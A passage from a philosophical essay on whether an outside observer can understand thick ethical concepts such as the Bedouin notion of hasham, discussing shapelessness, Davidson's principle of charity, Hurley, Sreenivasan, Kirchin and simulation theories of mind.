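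In his other reply, Blackburn accepts that some concepts are shapeless but denies that this harms non-cognitivism. According to Blomberg, Blackburn thinks that we are consistent enough if we worry when we react differently to two cases and cannot find a difference between them, even if the things we react to in the same way do not form a single kind. Blackburn can therefore agree that an outside observer would never master "funny" or "gross". But he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" have a descriptive shape, because we use such words to influence what people do, and people have to know what sort of conduct we mean. A concept with a shape is also easier to teach.

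This may be true, but it helps an observer less than it seems to. Children among the Awlad 'Ali who learn when to show *hasham* are also learning to care about their family's honour, which helps them judge the next case. A concept that is easy to teach to someone who is acquiring the values behind it can therefore be hard to teach to someone who ignores them.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, defend the separation more thoroughly. They hold that we can analyse thick concepts into description and thin evaluation, but accept that nobody can work out what an interesting thick concept covers without making some evaluations. They think McDowell and Williams wrongly assumed that, in any such analysis, the description alone must settle what the concept covers. It does for an ethnic slur like "Kraut", which covers all Germans. For other concepts, Elstein and Hurka leave gaps in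 the description, which users fill by evaluating.

They take justice in distribution as an example. On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has some features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The analysis does not specify those features, so an egalitarian who thinks equality is what matters can disagree about what is just with someone who thinks it is giving people what they deserve, though both use the same concept. An observer who knows only the descriptive part of the concept will not expect anyone to call helping a stranger just in this sense, because it is not a distribution. But he cannot tell which distributions the insiders will call just until he knows which ones they think are good.

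The description of a virtue includes an evaluation. According to Elstein and Hurka, an act is courageous, roughly, if someone accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods greater than the harm, and the act is good for that reason. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth more than the lives they lost. A man who defies a robber's demand for "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy because a nickel is worth much less than his life. Integrity works similarly. Someone who keeps building up his beer-mat collection while the Nazis take over his country has stuck to his project, but few people would call this integrity.

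Elstein and Hurka use the same idea to answer Hilary Putnam, who argued that no analysis of this sort could capture cruelty. He pointed out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused dreadful pain without being cruel, whereas someone who corrupts a gifted young person in order to ruin her talent may be very cruel without causing obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that a cruel person causes some evil, either because he wants it or because he is indifferent to it. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and the ruined talent that the corrupter wants is an evil. If they are right, an observer should expect that a community which sees nothing bad in a wasted talent will not consider the corrupter cruel.

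So an observer who accepts their analysis still has to find out what the insiders value. Elstein and Hurka distinguish what a community means a concept to cover, which depends on what its members believe to be good, from what it actually covers, which depends on what is good. To predict what the members will say, the observer needs to know only what they believe to be good.

The analysis also gives the observer more kinds of evidence. Someone who calls the Spartans courageous is evaluating Greek civilisation as well as their stand, and if that civilisation was worth dying for, it was also worth promoting in peacetime. The observer can therefore learn something about which deaths people will call courageous by watching what they spend money on when nobody is in danger. For *hasham*, an analysis of this kind might be that a woman freely defers to people who deserve it, and that her deference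 is good for that reason. The observer can learn who the Awlad 'Ali think deserves deference from how they treat a man at a wedding or in a quarrel over sheep, as well as from which women cover themselves in front of him.

### Whether the trouble comes from evaluation

Väyrynen accepts for the sake of argument that rules for evaluative words break down at new cases, but he thinks this probably has nothing to do with the words being evaluative. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in terms that do not presuppose them. It is hard to say what painful experiences have in common except that they are painful, and Väyrynen thinks "painful" is not an evaluative word. Biologists also cannot replace their concepts of bodily structures with lists of genes, because an animal sometimes develops normally without a gene they would expect it to need. Väyrynen argues that each failure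 shows at most that we cannot state what a word covers without using that word.

This undermines the quick argument that if the observer's rules for *hasham* keep failing, he must imagine the community's outlook. Nobody thinks we have to imagine the outlook of horse owners to learn which animals are horses. Such failures may show only that he needs the concept of *hasham*, just as he needs the concept of a horse.

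We get better evidence that evaluation matters from how an observer's predictions are corrected than from a failed rule, which is not enough on its own. A child who mistakes a donkey for a horse needs to see a few more donkeys. When Abu-Lughod put the wrong garment in the washtub, the women corrected her by saying "Men pray" rather than by showing her more examples. The remark told her why it mattered to keep the clothes apart, and someone who understood it could sort garments that nobody had mentioned. If learning about a concern improves an observer's judgment in cases he has never discussed, then the insiders' use of the concept probably depends on that concern.

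Väyrynen also argues that many evaluative words look more shapeless than they are because their standards vary with the context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee can differ greatly in age, but old bumblebees have something simple in common, since they have all lived longer than a certain time. "Selfish" may be similar. If the context determines how far people may favour themselves over others, everyone who goes further is selfish, and we can state that limit without using the word "selfish".

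But an observer has to find out where the limit is. He can look up how long bumblebees live. To find the limit for selfishness, he needs to know how much of their own interest people in the community expect one another to give up, and whether they expect more from a brother than from a neighbour. The insiders settle this by their values, though the selfish acts may well have a simple pattern once it is settled.

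### Whether the observer needs the feelings

Suppose the observer does have to understand the insiders' values. Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, asks whether the observer must also be able to feel as they do. Koons reads McDowell as saying that the observer must, and argues that this does not follow from shapelessness. If cruel acts have nothing in common that we can state in other terms, we need the concept of cruelty to recognise them. But this does not show that we need any particular emotion to have the concept.

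His counterexample is the concept of belief. Perhaps an endless variety of machines could have beliefs, and the states that made them believers might have nothing in common except being beliefs. The concept would then be shapeless in physical terms, but nobody needs a special kind of feeling to tell that someone believes it is raining.

Koons also gives examples of people who seem to understand moral concepts without having the concerns behind them. Robert Harris, a thrill killer, knew he was doing wrong and did not care. Koons also cites the philosopher Michael Stocker, who mentions successful confidence tricksters and interrogators. Stocker quotes David Shapiro's account, in *Neurotic Styles*, of a psychopath who read a prison psychologist well enough to manipulate him.

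As an objection to McDowell, this is partly misdirected, because he says in a passage Koons quotes that an observer need not share the community's admiration. A confidence trickster does not share his victim's loyalty to her church, but he has thought hard about what it means to her, so he has made the attempt McDowell asks for. Koons's examples do count against anyone who holds that an observer must feel what insiders feel or care about what they care about.

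These examples are weaker evidence about an observer from another culture. Harris, unlike a foreign visitor, had lived among people who used the word "wrong", and he had years of correction to draw on. Shapiro adds that the psychopath's interest in the psychologist probably went no further than his own needs of the moment. A moral question that was of no use to him might have baffled him. None of these examples shows what went on in the person's mind. A trickster may rely on a detached theory of his victim, or he may briefly feel the pull of her loyalty and then exploit it.

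The imaginary word "plonk", which Koons borrows from Gopal Sreenivasan, is a better model for an observer. Members of a tribe that believes in its own superiority express their pride partly by calling some people "plonk", which implies that those people's interests count for no more than an animal's. An outsider who thinks the tribe is no better than anyone else can learn the word. She has to know that pride gives the practice its point, what the tribe takes pride in, and what counts as an expression of it. She may or may not need to imagine feeling proud. She cannot learn the word by ignoring the pride and looking for what all the people called "plonk" have in common.

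### A pattern that nobody can find

People who say that no description can replace a thick concept may mean only that the word's meaning does not include such a description, which Elstein and Hurka accept. They may instead mean that there is a descriptive pattern but people cannot find it without relying on the evaluation. Or they may mean that there is no pattern at all, which is the shapelessness thesis as Väyrynen and Roberts understand it. Väyrynen warns that a pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words, or even to think of, would still be a pattern, so the concept would not be shapeless.

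Elstein and Hurka think all and only the things under a thick concept always share some property, even though we can't learn which from the word's meaning. Roberts concludes that if there is such a property, an outsider could in principle learn to copy the insiders without considering their values, but he is very unlikely to do so because the property is so hard to detect directly. If the concept is shapeless, there is no such property to detect, and he cannot succeed however clever he is.

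For a human observer, there is little difference between the two. An anthropologist may see a few hundred occasions on which a woman covers herself or doesn't, and he will not find a hidden pattern in them. The difference would matter for a learner that could absorb millions of cases. Suppose we give it descriptions of who was present, their ages, how they were related and what they had done, along with whether the Awlad 'Ali approved of the woman's conduct, and then ask it about new cases.

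If the learner did badly, that would be weak evidence that no pattern exists. The concept might be shapeless, but the pattern might also be too complicated for even this learner to find, or we might have left out a fact that mattered, such as an old feud.

Success would tell us more. It would show that something can learn to predict the verdicts from the descriptions alone, but not that the learner had found a pattern. According to Blomberg, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that connectionist models, which are networks that learn from examples without explicit rules, show that a creature in the natural world might master a shapeless concept. Such a network may judge each new case by its likeness to many old ones, in different respects each time, even if there is no one respect in which all the cases are alike. If we count whatever the network computes as a pattern, then any concept that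 a machine can learn has a shape by definition, and McDowell need not disagree.

The learner might also have picked up the values. The verdicts it learned from were given by people who cared about honour, and the simplest way to predict them may be to track something very like honour. We could test this by telling the learner that the women have joined a movement that values modesty as a way of coming closer to God. If it revised its predictions sensibly without seeing new verdicts, it would be using more than a record of similarities among old cases. Language models are not a clear example of a learner that has only neutral descriptions, because the text they learn from is full of praise, blame and explanations of both.

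A learner that relied only on old cases would find new kinds of situation hard to judge. Suppose a cousin comes into the tent holding up a phone, with the family's eldest uncle on the screen. None of the recorded cases involves a man who is present only on a screen. A person who knows that covering expresses deference would at least know to ask whether the uncle would feel slighted if his niece did not cover.

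### How much imagining is left

An observer can learn a concept like *gopa*, or repeat verdicts that people have already given, without imagining anything. But the insiders' values help to settle what a concept like *hasham* or courage covers, so he has to take account of those values to apply it to new cases. Elstein and Hurka agree with McDowell about this, although they disagree with him about whether thick concepts can be analysed.

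An observer can take account of people's values without imagining having them. He can know that the Awlad 'Ali despise cowardice and reason from that, much as he might reason from knowing that they dislike pork. This is often enough when only one value is relevant. For example, he doesn't need to put himself in a woman's place to predict that she will lose respect for a man who ran away.

He will have more trouble when several values conflict. In Elstein and Hurka's example, a father cares twenty times as much about his own child's happiness as about a stranger's. He is nepotistic if a child's happiness matters only ten times as much from a parent's point of view, but not if it matters thirty times as much. An observer who knew the figure a community accepts could calculate its verdict. But no insider could tell him the figure, and most would find the question odd. They know where nepotism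 begins by considering particular fathers.

The observer of *hasham* is in the same position when the disgraced old man turns out to be the woman's father-in-law, who has come to the tent because his wife has died. The observer can list the man's age, cowardice and grief, and the woman's dependence on his family, and still have no idea what she will do. If he imagines depending on this family and having this man walk in, he may find that one consideration outweighs the rest. He may be wrong, but he now has a prediction he can check, which he could not get from the list. A learner with millions of cases might not need to imagine any of this, and neither might an observer with a complete theory of what the Awlad 'Ali value and how much. Real observers have neither, so they will usually need to imagine the insiders' concerns when those concerns conflict in a new case. This is weaker than Williams's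 strongest claim, that an observer cannot understand a thick concept at all without identifying imaginatively with the people who use it.

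## Whether the observer must come to agree

An observer who only imagines what the Awlad 'Ali care about can keep his own values. Some philosophers doubt that he could understand *hasham* this way. They think nobody can understand a community's ethical outlook while rejecting most of it, so anyone who understood *hasham* would already agree with much of what the Awlad 'Ali think about honour. The best-known argument for this view is Susan Hurley's, which builds on the American philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of how we understand speech. If the argument works, Williams's observer, who understands a concept without sharing its users' values, cannot exist.

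### The principle of charity

Davidson asked how someone could begin to understand an unknown language without already knowing what its speakers believe. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and an interpreter cannot observe either directly. Davidson illustrated the problem with two easily confused kinds of sailing boat. A ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome yawl. He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. You reach this interpretation by assuming that he is right about the boat.

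An interpreter of an unknown language has to make this assumption about nearly everything. Koons imagines speakers who utter a sentence when, and only when, the sun is shining. The interpreter supposes that they believe the sun is shining, and translates the sentence accordingly. If she supposed instead that they were usually wrong about the weather, the sentence could mean almost anything. Davidson called this the principle of charity. To interpret people at all, we have to count most of their beliefs as true by our own best view of what is true.

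In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer explains that charity has two parts. The interpreter must find people's attitudes largely coherent, so that someone who thinks Harry is a bachelor also thinks Harry is a man and is not married. She must also interpret them as responding to the features of their surroundings that she would respond to in their place.

Charity allows for mistakes. In *The Problem of Objectivity*, Davidson warns that the sentence "most beliefs can be false" is ambiguous. Almost any one of our beliefs might be false, but most of them could not be false together, because having a false belief requires having related true ones. For example, a hiker who mistakes a stick for a snake has to know roughly what snakes are like.

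### From charity to ethics

Hurley's argument applies charity to ethical sentences. Koons explains it using Gopal Sreenivasan's reconstruction. The interpreter matches the ethical sentences that the speakers hold true with ethical sentences that she holds true, as she did with the sentences about the sun. If she succeeds with most of them, she agrees with most of the speakers' ethics. If she then says that their outlook is largely false, either she has matched the sentences badly and so has not understood the outlook, or she is contradicting herself. So an anthropologist cannot coherently claim both to understand an ethical outlook and to reject most of it.

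Hurley's interpreter has to accept the matching sentences, and on Davidson's view this means she has to share the values they express. He argues in another essay, *Expressing Evaluations*, that accepting an evaluative sentence relates to valuing in the same way that accepting a descriptive sentence relates to believing. Someone who accepts that it would be good to eradicate poverty places a value on eradicating it. She could commend the idea at a dinner party without thinking it desirable, but then she would only be representing herself as accepting it.

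Hurley further concluded that any evidence for the interpreter's ethical sentences must also support the sentences the interpreter has matched with them. If so, two communities would always share some standard for settling their ethical disagreements.

### How much agreement charity requires

The argument moves too quickly from agreement on most beliefs to agreement on most ethical beliefs. A devout believer and his atheist friend agree that somebody told a joke, that the priest was in the room, that priests are human, and so on for thousands of beliefs. This might satisfy the principle of charity even if they agreed about nothing to do with blasphemy. According to Lillehammer, Davidson does apply charity separately to desires, so an interpreter must also find that people generally want what she would want. But most of us want food, warmth and company, including people whose ethics we find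 appalling.

Lillehammer argues that Davidson is entitled to expect agreement only on fairly basic values. The clearest examples are formal ones, such as being consistent and taking account of all one's evidence. Davidson thought that questions of fairness, justice and social welfare are remote from the values that make someone a rational agent, and he expected people to disagree about them. They may still agree that justice matters. But as Lillehammer remarks, liberals, communists and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, and that agreement does little to help people caught in conflicts between them.

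Davidson's statements seem to support different answers. He wrote that if we understand people's words, "we already share their way of life", which sounds like Hurley's conclusion. Elsewhere he called maximizing agreement a confused ideal and said that interpreters aim at understanding. Turska used this remark as an epigraph for an article on the philosophy of anthropology.

Hurley may also have held a milder view than the argument named after her. In a passage that Lillehammer quotes, she writes that evaluative constraints on interpretation work at the level of "pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness". The interpreter need not accept other people's answers to hard ethical questions, only that they are right to pose the questions in the evaluative terms they use. Two friends can disagree about whether to lie to a dying man, for example, and still understand each other, provided both see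 that honesty and kindness bear on the question.

An observer doesn't even have to accept the terms of a thick concept to understand it. When Oscar Wilde answered in court that "blasphemous" was not a word of his, he was refusing to discuss the question in his questioner's terms. If he had to accept those terms to understand them, he did not know what he was refusing. It is more plausible that he understood them very well and refused them for that reason.

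### A language with no words to match

Sreenivasan replied to Hurley in "Understanding Alien Morals" (2001), where he defended anthropologists who say they understand outlooks they believe are largely false. He invented a language, Q, with many thick terms that have no equivalent in the interpreter's language. One of them is "plonk", which a proud tribe applies to people whose interests it thinks count for no more than an animal's.

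An interpreter who keeps to Davidson's method cannot translate "plonk". She needs a sentence that she holds true whenever the tribe holds it true that someone is plonk. But she does not think the tribe is superior to anyone, or that any person's interests count for as little as an animal's. If she borrowed the word, she would have a sentence with the right meaning, but she would think it false, or neither true nor false, whenever the tribe thought it true.

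A follower of Davidson might answer that Q is not really a language if nobody can interpret it by his method. Sreenivasan argues that this answer conflicts with Davidson's own account of meaning, on which an interpreter explains a sentence by stating the conditions under which it would be true. The interpreter of Q can state those conditions correctly in her own language and still believe that nothing meets them.

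She would have another way out if the people called plonk shared some neutral feature, say, if they were exactly the people born east of the river. She could then match "He is plonk" with "He was born east of the river", and she and the tribe would each accept a true sentence. For this to work with every thick term, what Sreenivasan calls the descriptive equivalence thesis would have to be true. This is the prescriptivists' assumption that every thick concept has a neutral substitute. Sreenivasan rejects it, as McDowell did.

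Kirchin accepts Sreenivasan's conclusion that we can understand an evaluation without accepting it, but denies that Hurley and Davidson are committed to descriptive equivalence. He doesn't say why, but one reason is that an interpreter who shares the speakers' values can match their evaluative words with her own, so she doesn't need neutral ones. She would need neutral substitutes only for terms expressing values she lacks, and Sreenivasan gave Q a great many such terms.

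Koons thinks Davidson went wrong by assuming that we cannot understand what we cannot translate. People who live in Germany learn to use *gemütlich* without looking for an English equivalent, and fluent speakers stop translating altogether. Sreenivasan calls this "going native", a slightly unfortunate phrase, because a learner who talks like the tribe need not come to believe that it is superior. We can also learn a foreign concept from a long explanation. Readers can follow the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's explanation of the Zande word *mangu* without believing any of it. He explained *mangu* as a substance in the bodies of certain people, which an autopsy reveals in the dead and oracles are supposed to detect in the living. The word can also mean the psychic influence through which this substance is believed to harm other people's health and property.

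*Mangu* and "plonk" are convenient examples for Koons because an observer can reject what insiders say with them as false. But an observer has no reason to think it false that a particular woman showed *hasham* before her uncle. If he thinks it true, Hurley might say that he has agreed with the insiders, but he has agreed only in the way that Williams's outsider agrees with the schoolboy who says that Robertson is at Weeds. He accepts the statement as true without making the concept his own. He can therefore accept many such statements by the Awlad 'Ali without acquiring their reason to veil.

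### Which insiders to agree with

*Taking the concepts of others seriously* (Edward 2016) discusses an argument by the anthropologists Amiria Henare, Martin Holbraad and Sari Wastell that we fail to take a people's concept seriously if we imply that it refers to nothing real. Their example is a group of Cuban diviners who say that a certain powder is power. The anthropologists recommend saying that the diviners live in a different world, where the powder really is power.

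Edward asks what an anthropologist should do when some members of a group believe in witches and others don't. If we say that the believers live in a world with witches and the doubters in a world without them, we treat their disagreement as a misunderstanding, which seems less respectful than saying that one side is wrong. The case is also a problem for the view that understanding requires agreement, since the anthropologist may understand both sides but cannot agree with both. The doubter, who has heard about witches since childhood, presumably understands the word as well as his neighbours do. If he can understand it without believing in witches, disbelief alone does not prevent a foreigner from understanding it.

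Edward adds that we can value a concept without thinking that it refers to anything. Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires do not exist, only states of the brain. But they could still use the concepts of belief and desire to predict that a person who asks for some of your cake will take it if you offer. Similarly, an observer can use *witch* to predict whom the villagers will avoid.

### From *taboo* to *schmaboo*

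Sreenivasan's language makes it plausible that someone could understand an evaluation she rejects, but does not show how. Kirchin's distinction between appreciating an evaluation and sincerely holding it suggests an answer. He thinks an observer needs to share only some more general interest that the concept expresses in order to appreciate the evaluation. He reads Williams's remark about sharing an "evaluative interest" in this way.

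Kirchin's anthropologist begins with people who have the concept *taboo*, as she does, but apply it to foods or games that she considers harmless. She takes calling an act taboo to mean that it breaks a serious rule and will have serious consequences, which is more than saying it is forbidden. When she sees people recoil from a dish and shun the man who ate it, she recognises the reaction, though she sees nothing wrong with the dish. She may be surprised by which things they judge taboo, but she understands what kind of judgment they are making.

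She can then use *taboo* as a starting point for understanding *schmaboo*, the prohibition that applies only to disabled people's activities, lapses after dark and carries the death penalty. At first she will probably translate it as "taboo". As the translation keeps failing and she finds limits on the concept that make little sense to her, she learns where *schmaboo* differs from her own concept. She may be unsure whether the people have a different concept or are applying the same one in an unfamiliar way, much as you may be unsure whether your companion is wrong about the boat or uses "yawl" differently. Kirchin doubts that there is a sharp line between the two possibilities and thinks she will have to judge case by case.

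On this answer, Davidson is partly right, because the anthropologist shares an interest with these people and could not have begun without it. That interest is in marking some conduct as beyond the pale, but she shares none of their views about disabled people. Kirchin also distinguishes the general reason for having a concept from the particular approvals and disapprovals that people express with it. The anthropologist must appreciate why they condemn each act they call *schmaboo*, but she does not have to condemn any of those acts herself.

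### How general the shared interest can be

Probably every community has an interest in marking some conduct as unacceptable. An interest this general will help the anthropologist recognise that *schmaboo* is a prohibition, but it won't help her work out what the prohibition covers. If a disabled man is mending a net outdoors at noon during a total eclipse, for example, she still couldn't say whether the prohibition has lapsed.

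Kirchin does not say why it lapses after dark, and the answer depends on the reason. Perhaps the people think the sun is a god who takes offence at what he sees. The man would then be excused during the eclipse, and also whenever he was indoors. Or perhaps they work together by day and believe that a disabled person's activity brings bad luck on their work. In that case the eclipse would make no difference, but he might be excused on a holiday. The anthropologist's own sense that some things are beyond the pale fits both explanations equally well.

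The interests the observer shares with the community are too general for her to predict its verdict. She would need a more specific concern, such as a dread of offending the sun, and she rejects any concern specific enough to settle the case. Kirchin's account therefore depends on imagination more than his talk of shared interests suggests. He mentions imagination, pretence and role-play, but leaves the details to the philosophy of mind.

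The observer can draw on her own experience to imagine the outlook. She may remember not wanting to swear in front of her grandmother, even though swearing would have harmed nobody. If she pictures the sun watching her in the same way, she can ask whether she would still feel watched during an eclipse. She has felt this reluctance herself, and she imagines feeling it about something that does not actually trouble her.

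Some concepts require an observer to stretch his own concerns in this way more than others do. A wish for respect is too general to explain why a woman covers before her uncle but not before her younger cousin. A wish not to seem to set oneself above the people one depends on is specific enough to explain the difference, and many observers have felt it towards an employer or a mother-in-law. An observer may therefore share a concern that guides some verdicts about *hasham*, and need imagination mainly for what the Awlad 'Ali attach to it, such as the thought that one woman's conduct can lower her whole family's standing. For *schmaboo*, he would have to imagine nearly everything that decides a case.

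### When no concept is close

An observer may have no concept like *taboo* to start from. Koons imagines Martians with a moral concept, Φ. Occasionally a human being does something that makes every Martian in the area run away screaming and kill themselves. The actions that cause this seem to us to have nothing in common. Koons thinks we should then defer to the Martians and stop if one of them warns us that we are about to do something Φ.

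Deferring to the Martians in this way would save lives, but a person who did so would not understand Φ and could not recognise the next case without a Martian to warn her. Agreeing with the Martians would not give her the concept either. Even if she resolved to accept everything they believe about Φ, and to care about it as much as they do, she would still not know what to avoid.

Koons suspects that such concepts are possible. Damage to the left parietal lobe can leave people confused about left and right, and he takes this as a sign that they have lost the concepts. Perhaps all human beings lack concepts that other creatures would find just as basic. Davidson would object that if we had nothing in common with the Martians, we would have no reason to think they had a concept at all. But in Koons's story we do have something in common with them, since we can see that they are terrified and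 we know what terror is. Koons allows that we might learn to follow their concepts after living among them for long enough.

Human communities are much closer to one another than this, and an observer who has no single concept near the one he is studying can often approximate it by combining several of his own. The less his own concepts resemble it, the more he must rely on insiders to correct him.

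### People who have stopped believing

A woman who grew up believing in chastity but no longer does is perhaps the most awkward case for Hurley. If understanding an outlook required accepting most of it, she should have lost her understanding when she lost her belief. But she can still tell which of her cousins' actions her parents would consider unchaste.

Moore describes people like her in a discussion of Williams, who held that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Williams imagined a very traditional society whose members hardly ever question their practices. They may know many things that they express with thick concepts, and may lose this knowledge once they start to ask whether they should think in those terms. Kirchin explains Moore's point that part of the justification for an ethical concept may itself be ethical. The woman used to defend chastity by saying that it kept a girl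 pure. When she stopped thinking in terms of purity, she lost both the concept of chastity and her defence of it. On Moore's account, people in her position may one day recover their lost knowledge through social forces, but never while fully reflecting on their concepts.

A defender of Hurley can reply that the woman learned the concept while she still believed in chastity. Her case shows that someone can still understand a concept after ceasing to endorse it, and leaves open whether anyone could come to understand it without endorsing it first. She is therefore weaker evidence than she may seem that a foreign observer could do so. But Hurley's argument was supposed to show that nobody could coherently claim to understand an ethical outlook and think it largely false. If the woman has given up most of her parents' ethics along with chastity, she makes exactly this claim, and few people are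 better placed to make it.

Her grasp may also become outdated if she loses touch with the insiders, but sharing their faith would not prevent this. Suppose she left home twenty years ago, and rents there have since risen so much that engaged couples have begun to share flats, in separate rooms, to save money. Her parents' friends have argued about this and mostly decided that it is acceptable. She would say that they condemn it, because they would have done so when she left. A devout aunt who emigrated in the same year would make the same mistake. If the woman had stayed in town and visited her parents every Sunday, she would have heard the argument.

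Her grasp of the concept could also decay, and here her loss of belief does matter. The aunt applies the concept of chastity to her own conduct every day and feels ashamed when she falls short, but the woman no longer does this. Her judgments may become slow and uncertain, and if she resents her upbringing, she may come to remember it as stricter than it was. She can slow the decay by using the concept in other ways, for instance by explaining her parents to her own daughter, who wants to bring a boyfriend to stay. To do this well, she has to imagine caring about chastity again. She can draw on her memories, whereas a foreign observer has to imagine caring about it for the first time.

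## How to simulate an insider's outlook

A foreign observer who has to imagine caring about chastity for the first time can get some help from the philosophy of mind. Since the 1980s, philosophers of mind have debated how people work out what others think and feel, and some have described this kind of imagining step by step.

### Theory or simulation

According to a view called the theory-theory, each of us has a theory of psychology, most of which we could not put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Little Jimmy, who is happy every time he finds a dollar. If we know this and see him find one, we can infer that he is happy, much as we infer from a falling barometer that it will rain.

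Its rival is simulation theory. To predict my chess opponent's next move, I can imagine sitting on her side of the board and ask what I would do. I don't need a theory of how chess players decide, because I can apply my own ability to make decisions to her position. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed this account separately in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its most prominent defender. Precursors include David Hume and Adam Smith on sympathy, and the German idea that historians understand people by *Verstehen*, roughly, from the inside.

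One argument for simulation is that rules like the one about Jimmy have exceptions. He may not be happy if the dollar has just fallen out of his grandmother's purse. We could add this exception to the rule, but there would always be more. We seem to spot them by putting ourselves in Jimmy's place, even when we think we are just applying the rule.

The two sides are closer than their names suggest. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich are critics of simulation theory, but in *Rethinking Co-cognition* (1998) they repeat their earlier advice that if Stich wants to know what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, Stich should do the sum himself with a pencil. A simulator, in turn, has to know a good deal before he starts. An observer of the Awlad 'Ali must find out, by asking and watching, who is related to whom, who depends on whom, and what people say about a man who has run away from a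 fight. Simulation helps once he has these facts but still doesn't know how an insider would weigh them.

### Goldman's procedure

Goldman's version is the easiest to turn into instructions:

1. Find out what the other person believes, wants and cares about in the situation, and pretend to believe, want and care about the same things.
2. Let your own reasoning and feeling work on these pretended states as they would on real ones.
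3. Notice what comes out, and recognise it as a decision, a feeling or a judgment of a certain kind.
4. Attribute it to the other person.

Simulation theorists say the reasoning runs "off-line" in the second step. Frank is standing outside a café and wants a beer, so he goes in. If I imagine wanting a beer and standing outside the café, I decide in imagination to go in, but I stay where I am.

Throughout, the simulator must also keep his own beliefs and values from interfering, which Goldman calls quarantine. If I dislike beer and forget to set this aside, I will predict that Frank walks past. Quarantine also means keeping the desires I imagine from becoming my own, so I should not come away from the exercise wanting a beer.

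But the observer cannot quarantine all of his own beliefs. If I imagine that Rome is in France, I will conclude, still in imagination, that people in Rome speak French, because I really believe that people in France speak French. A simulation needs thousands of ordinary beliefs like this one, and nobody could list them all as things to pretend. The observer should therefore set aside only the beliefs and values on which the insider differs from him, and he can easily be wrong about which those are.

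### A woman and her husband's youngest brother

Suppose a woman of the Awlad 'Ali has been married for twenty years. When she came to live with her husband's family, his youngest brother was four, and she fed and washed him. The older men have since died or moved away, and at twenty-four he speaks for the family. One afternoon he comes into the tent with an old woman whose family has quarrelled with theirs and may be ready to make peace. Will his sister-in-law cover her face? She would not cover it for the old woman. Her brother-in-law now has authority over the household, but she also brought him up.

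The observer begins by pretending to believe that this young man speaks for the family and that the old woman will tell her relatives what she has seen. He pretends to depend on the household, to want people to respect it, and to be fond of the young man. He also pretends to admire self-control and to think that deferring voluntarily reflects well on a person. He sets aside his opinion that nobody should have to cover her face, and his habit of taking a covered face as a sign of fear. He keeps his real belief that visitors talk about the households they visit.

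The observer first imagines the young man coming in alone and complaining about the tea. Reaching for the veil would feel stiff, even unfriendly. Then he imagines the old woman coming in too. He pictures leaving his face bare and feels slightly uncomfortable, mostly on the young man's account, because she will see that the young man's own household still treats him as a child. When the observer imagines drawing the veil across, the discomfort goes. Veiling feels more like backing the young man up than shrinking from him. The observer did not set out to pretend either feeling.

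He recognises the result as a decision to cover and attributes it to the woman, without concluding that she ought to cover. He predicts that she will leave her face bare when her brother-in-law comes in alone, and cover it when the old woman is with him. He couldn't have got this prediction from a rule about rank, because her brother-in-law has the same rank on both occasions.

He may be wrong. Perhaps she has covered in front of her brother-in-law ever since he became head of the family, or perhaps she never does, since everyone knows she raised him. But he now has a prediction and a reason for it, and insiders can correct either. If they tell him that she would cover, but only because a bare face would make her look badly brought up, he has predicted what she would do but misunderstood why.

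So far he has worked out only what the woman would do. To find out whether people would say that she lacked *hasham* if she left her face bare, he now has to imagine being the old woman, who isn't fond of the young man and may be looking for something to criticize.

### How Gordon, Heal and Stueber differ

On Goldman's account, someone who simulates another person examines his own simulated state, classifies it, and attributes it to that person. Gordon thinks we can usually do without these steps. If I want to know what is going on in the mind of a certain Mr Tees, I can imagine being him, as an actor becomes a character, so that in my imagination "I" refers to him. According to Gordon, once I have done this I am representing his state of mind, and I don't need to examine my own or think in terms of beliefs and decisions.

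This seems right while the observer is imagining, since if he imagines that he, a visiting academic, has a veil, he will only find out what a visiting academic would do with it. But it cannot be right once he stops. Perner (1994) points out that when the identification is over, the simulator needs some access to his own states to say what the other person thinks. Williams's observer always has to do this, because his job is to say what the insiders would say. He also has to remember that there are alternatives to their outlook, which he could not do while wholly absorbed in being Mr Tees.

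Heal (1994) disagrees with Goldman about what kind of claim simulation theory makes. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, she imagines someone who can unhook his heart, feed it pretend inputs such as three flights of stairs, and use the result to predict how fast other people's hearts will beat. She argues that his heart would then serve as his tacit theory of hearts. If we simulate other people by unhooking mental machinery in the same way, there may be no real dispute between simulation theory and theory theory.

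Heal is concerned with how our abilities are related. A person can know all about bank rates without knowing anything about babies, but nobody can work out what you will conclude about bank rates without thinking about bank rates. On her view, we think about other people's thoughts by using, in a special way, our ability to think about their subject. She later called this "co-cognition". Heal accepts that we know some general truths of psychology, for instance that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but she doubts that anyone has a theory from which they could derive what particular beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. Such a theory would have to specify which background facts matter in each case. Attempts to write one down have run into great difficulty, yet theory-theorists suppose that small children have already mastered it.

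Heal's account suggests that an atheist who wants to understand blasphemy should think about God rather than about believers. She discusses a more precise version of this idea, proposed by the philosopher Martin Davies. To simulate someone who believes that God is listening, the atheist should imagine that God is listening, not that he himself believes it. If he imagines having the belief, he is still thinking about a believer. If he imagines that God is listening, he may notice that God would hear the joke even if it were whispered.

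In *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), Karsten Stueber considers how we explain past actions as well as how we predict future ones. We can often see that a man is angry without much thought. But to understand why he turned down a well-paid job, Stueber thinks we have to re-enact his reasons, by bringing his thoughts to mind and seeing how they could count in favour of refusing. Suppose the foreman's grandfather once cheated the man's grandfather. Whether this is a reason to refuse depends on what else the man believes and values, and we have no general theory for working out which of these are relevant. Re-enactment is useful when an observer sees something unexpected. If a woman covers her face when her brother-in-law comes in alone, the observer can ask what she might have seen in the situation that called for it. Stueber accepts that we may need to learn a good deal about a very different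 culture before we can re-enact its members' reasons.

### Whether the observer needs the concept first

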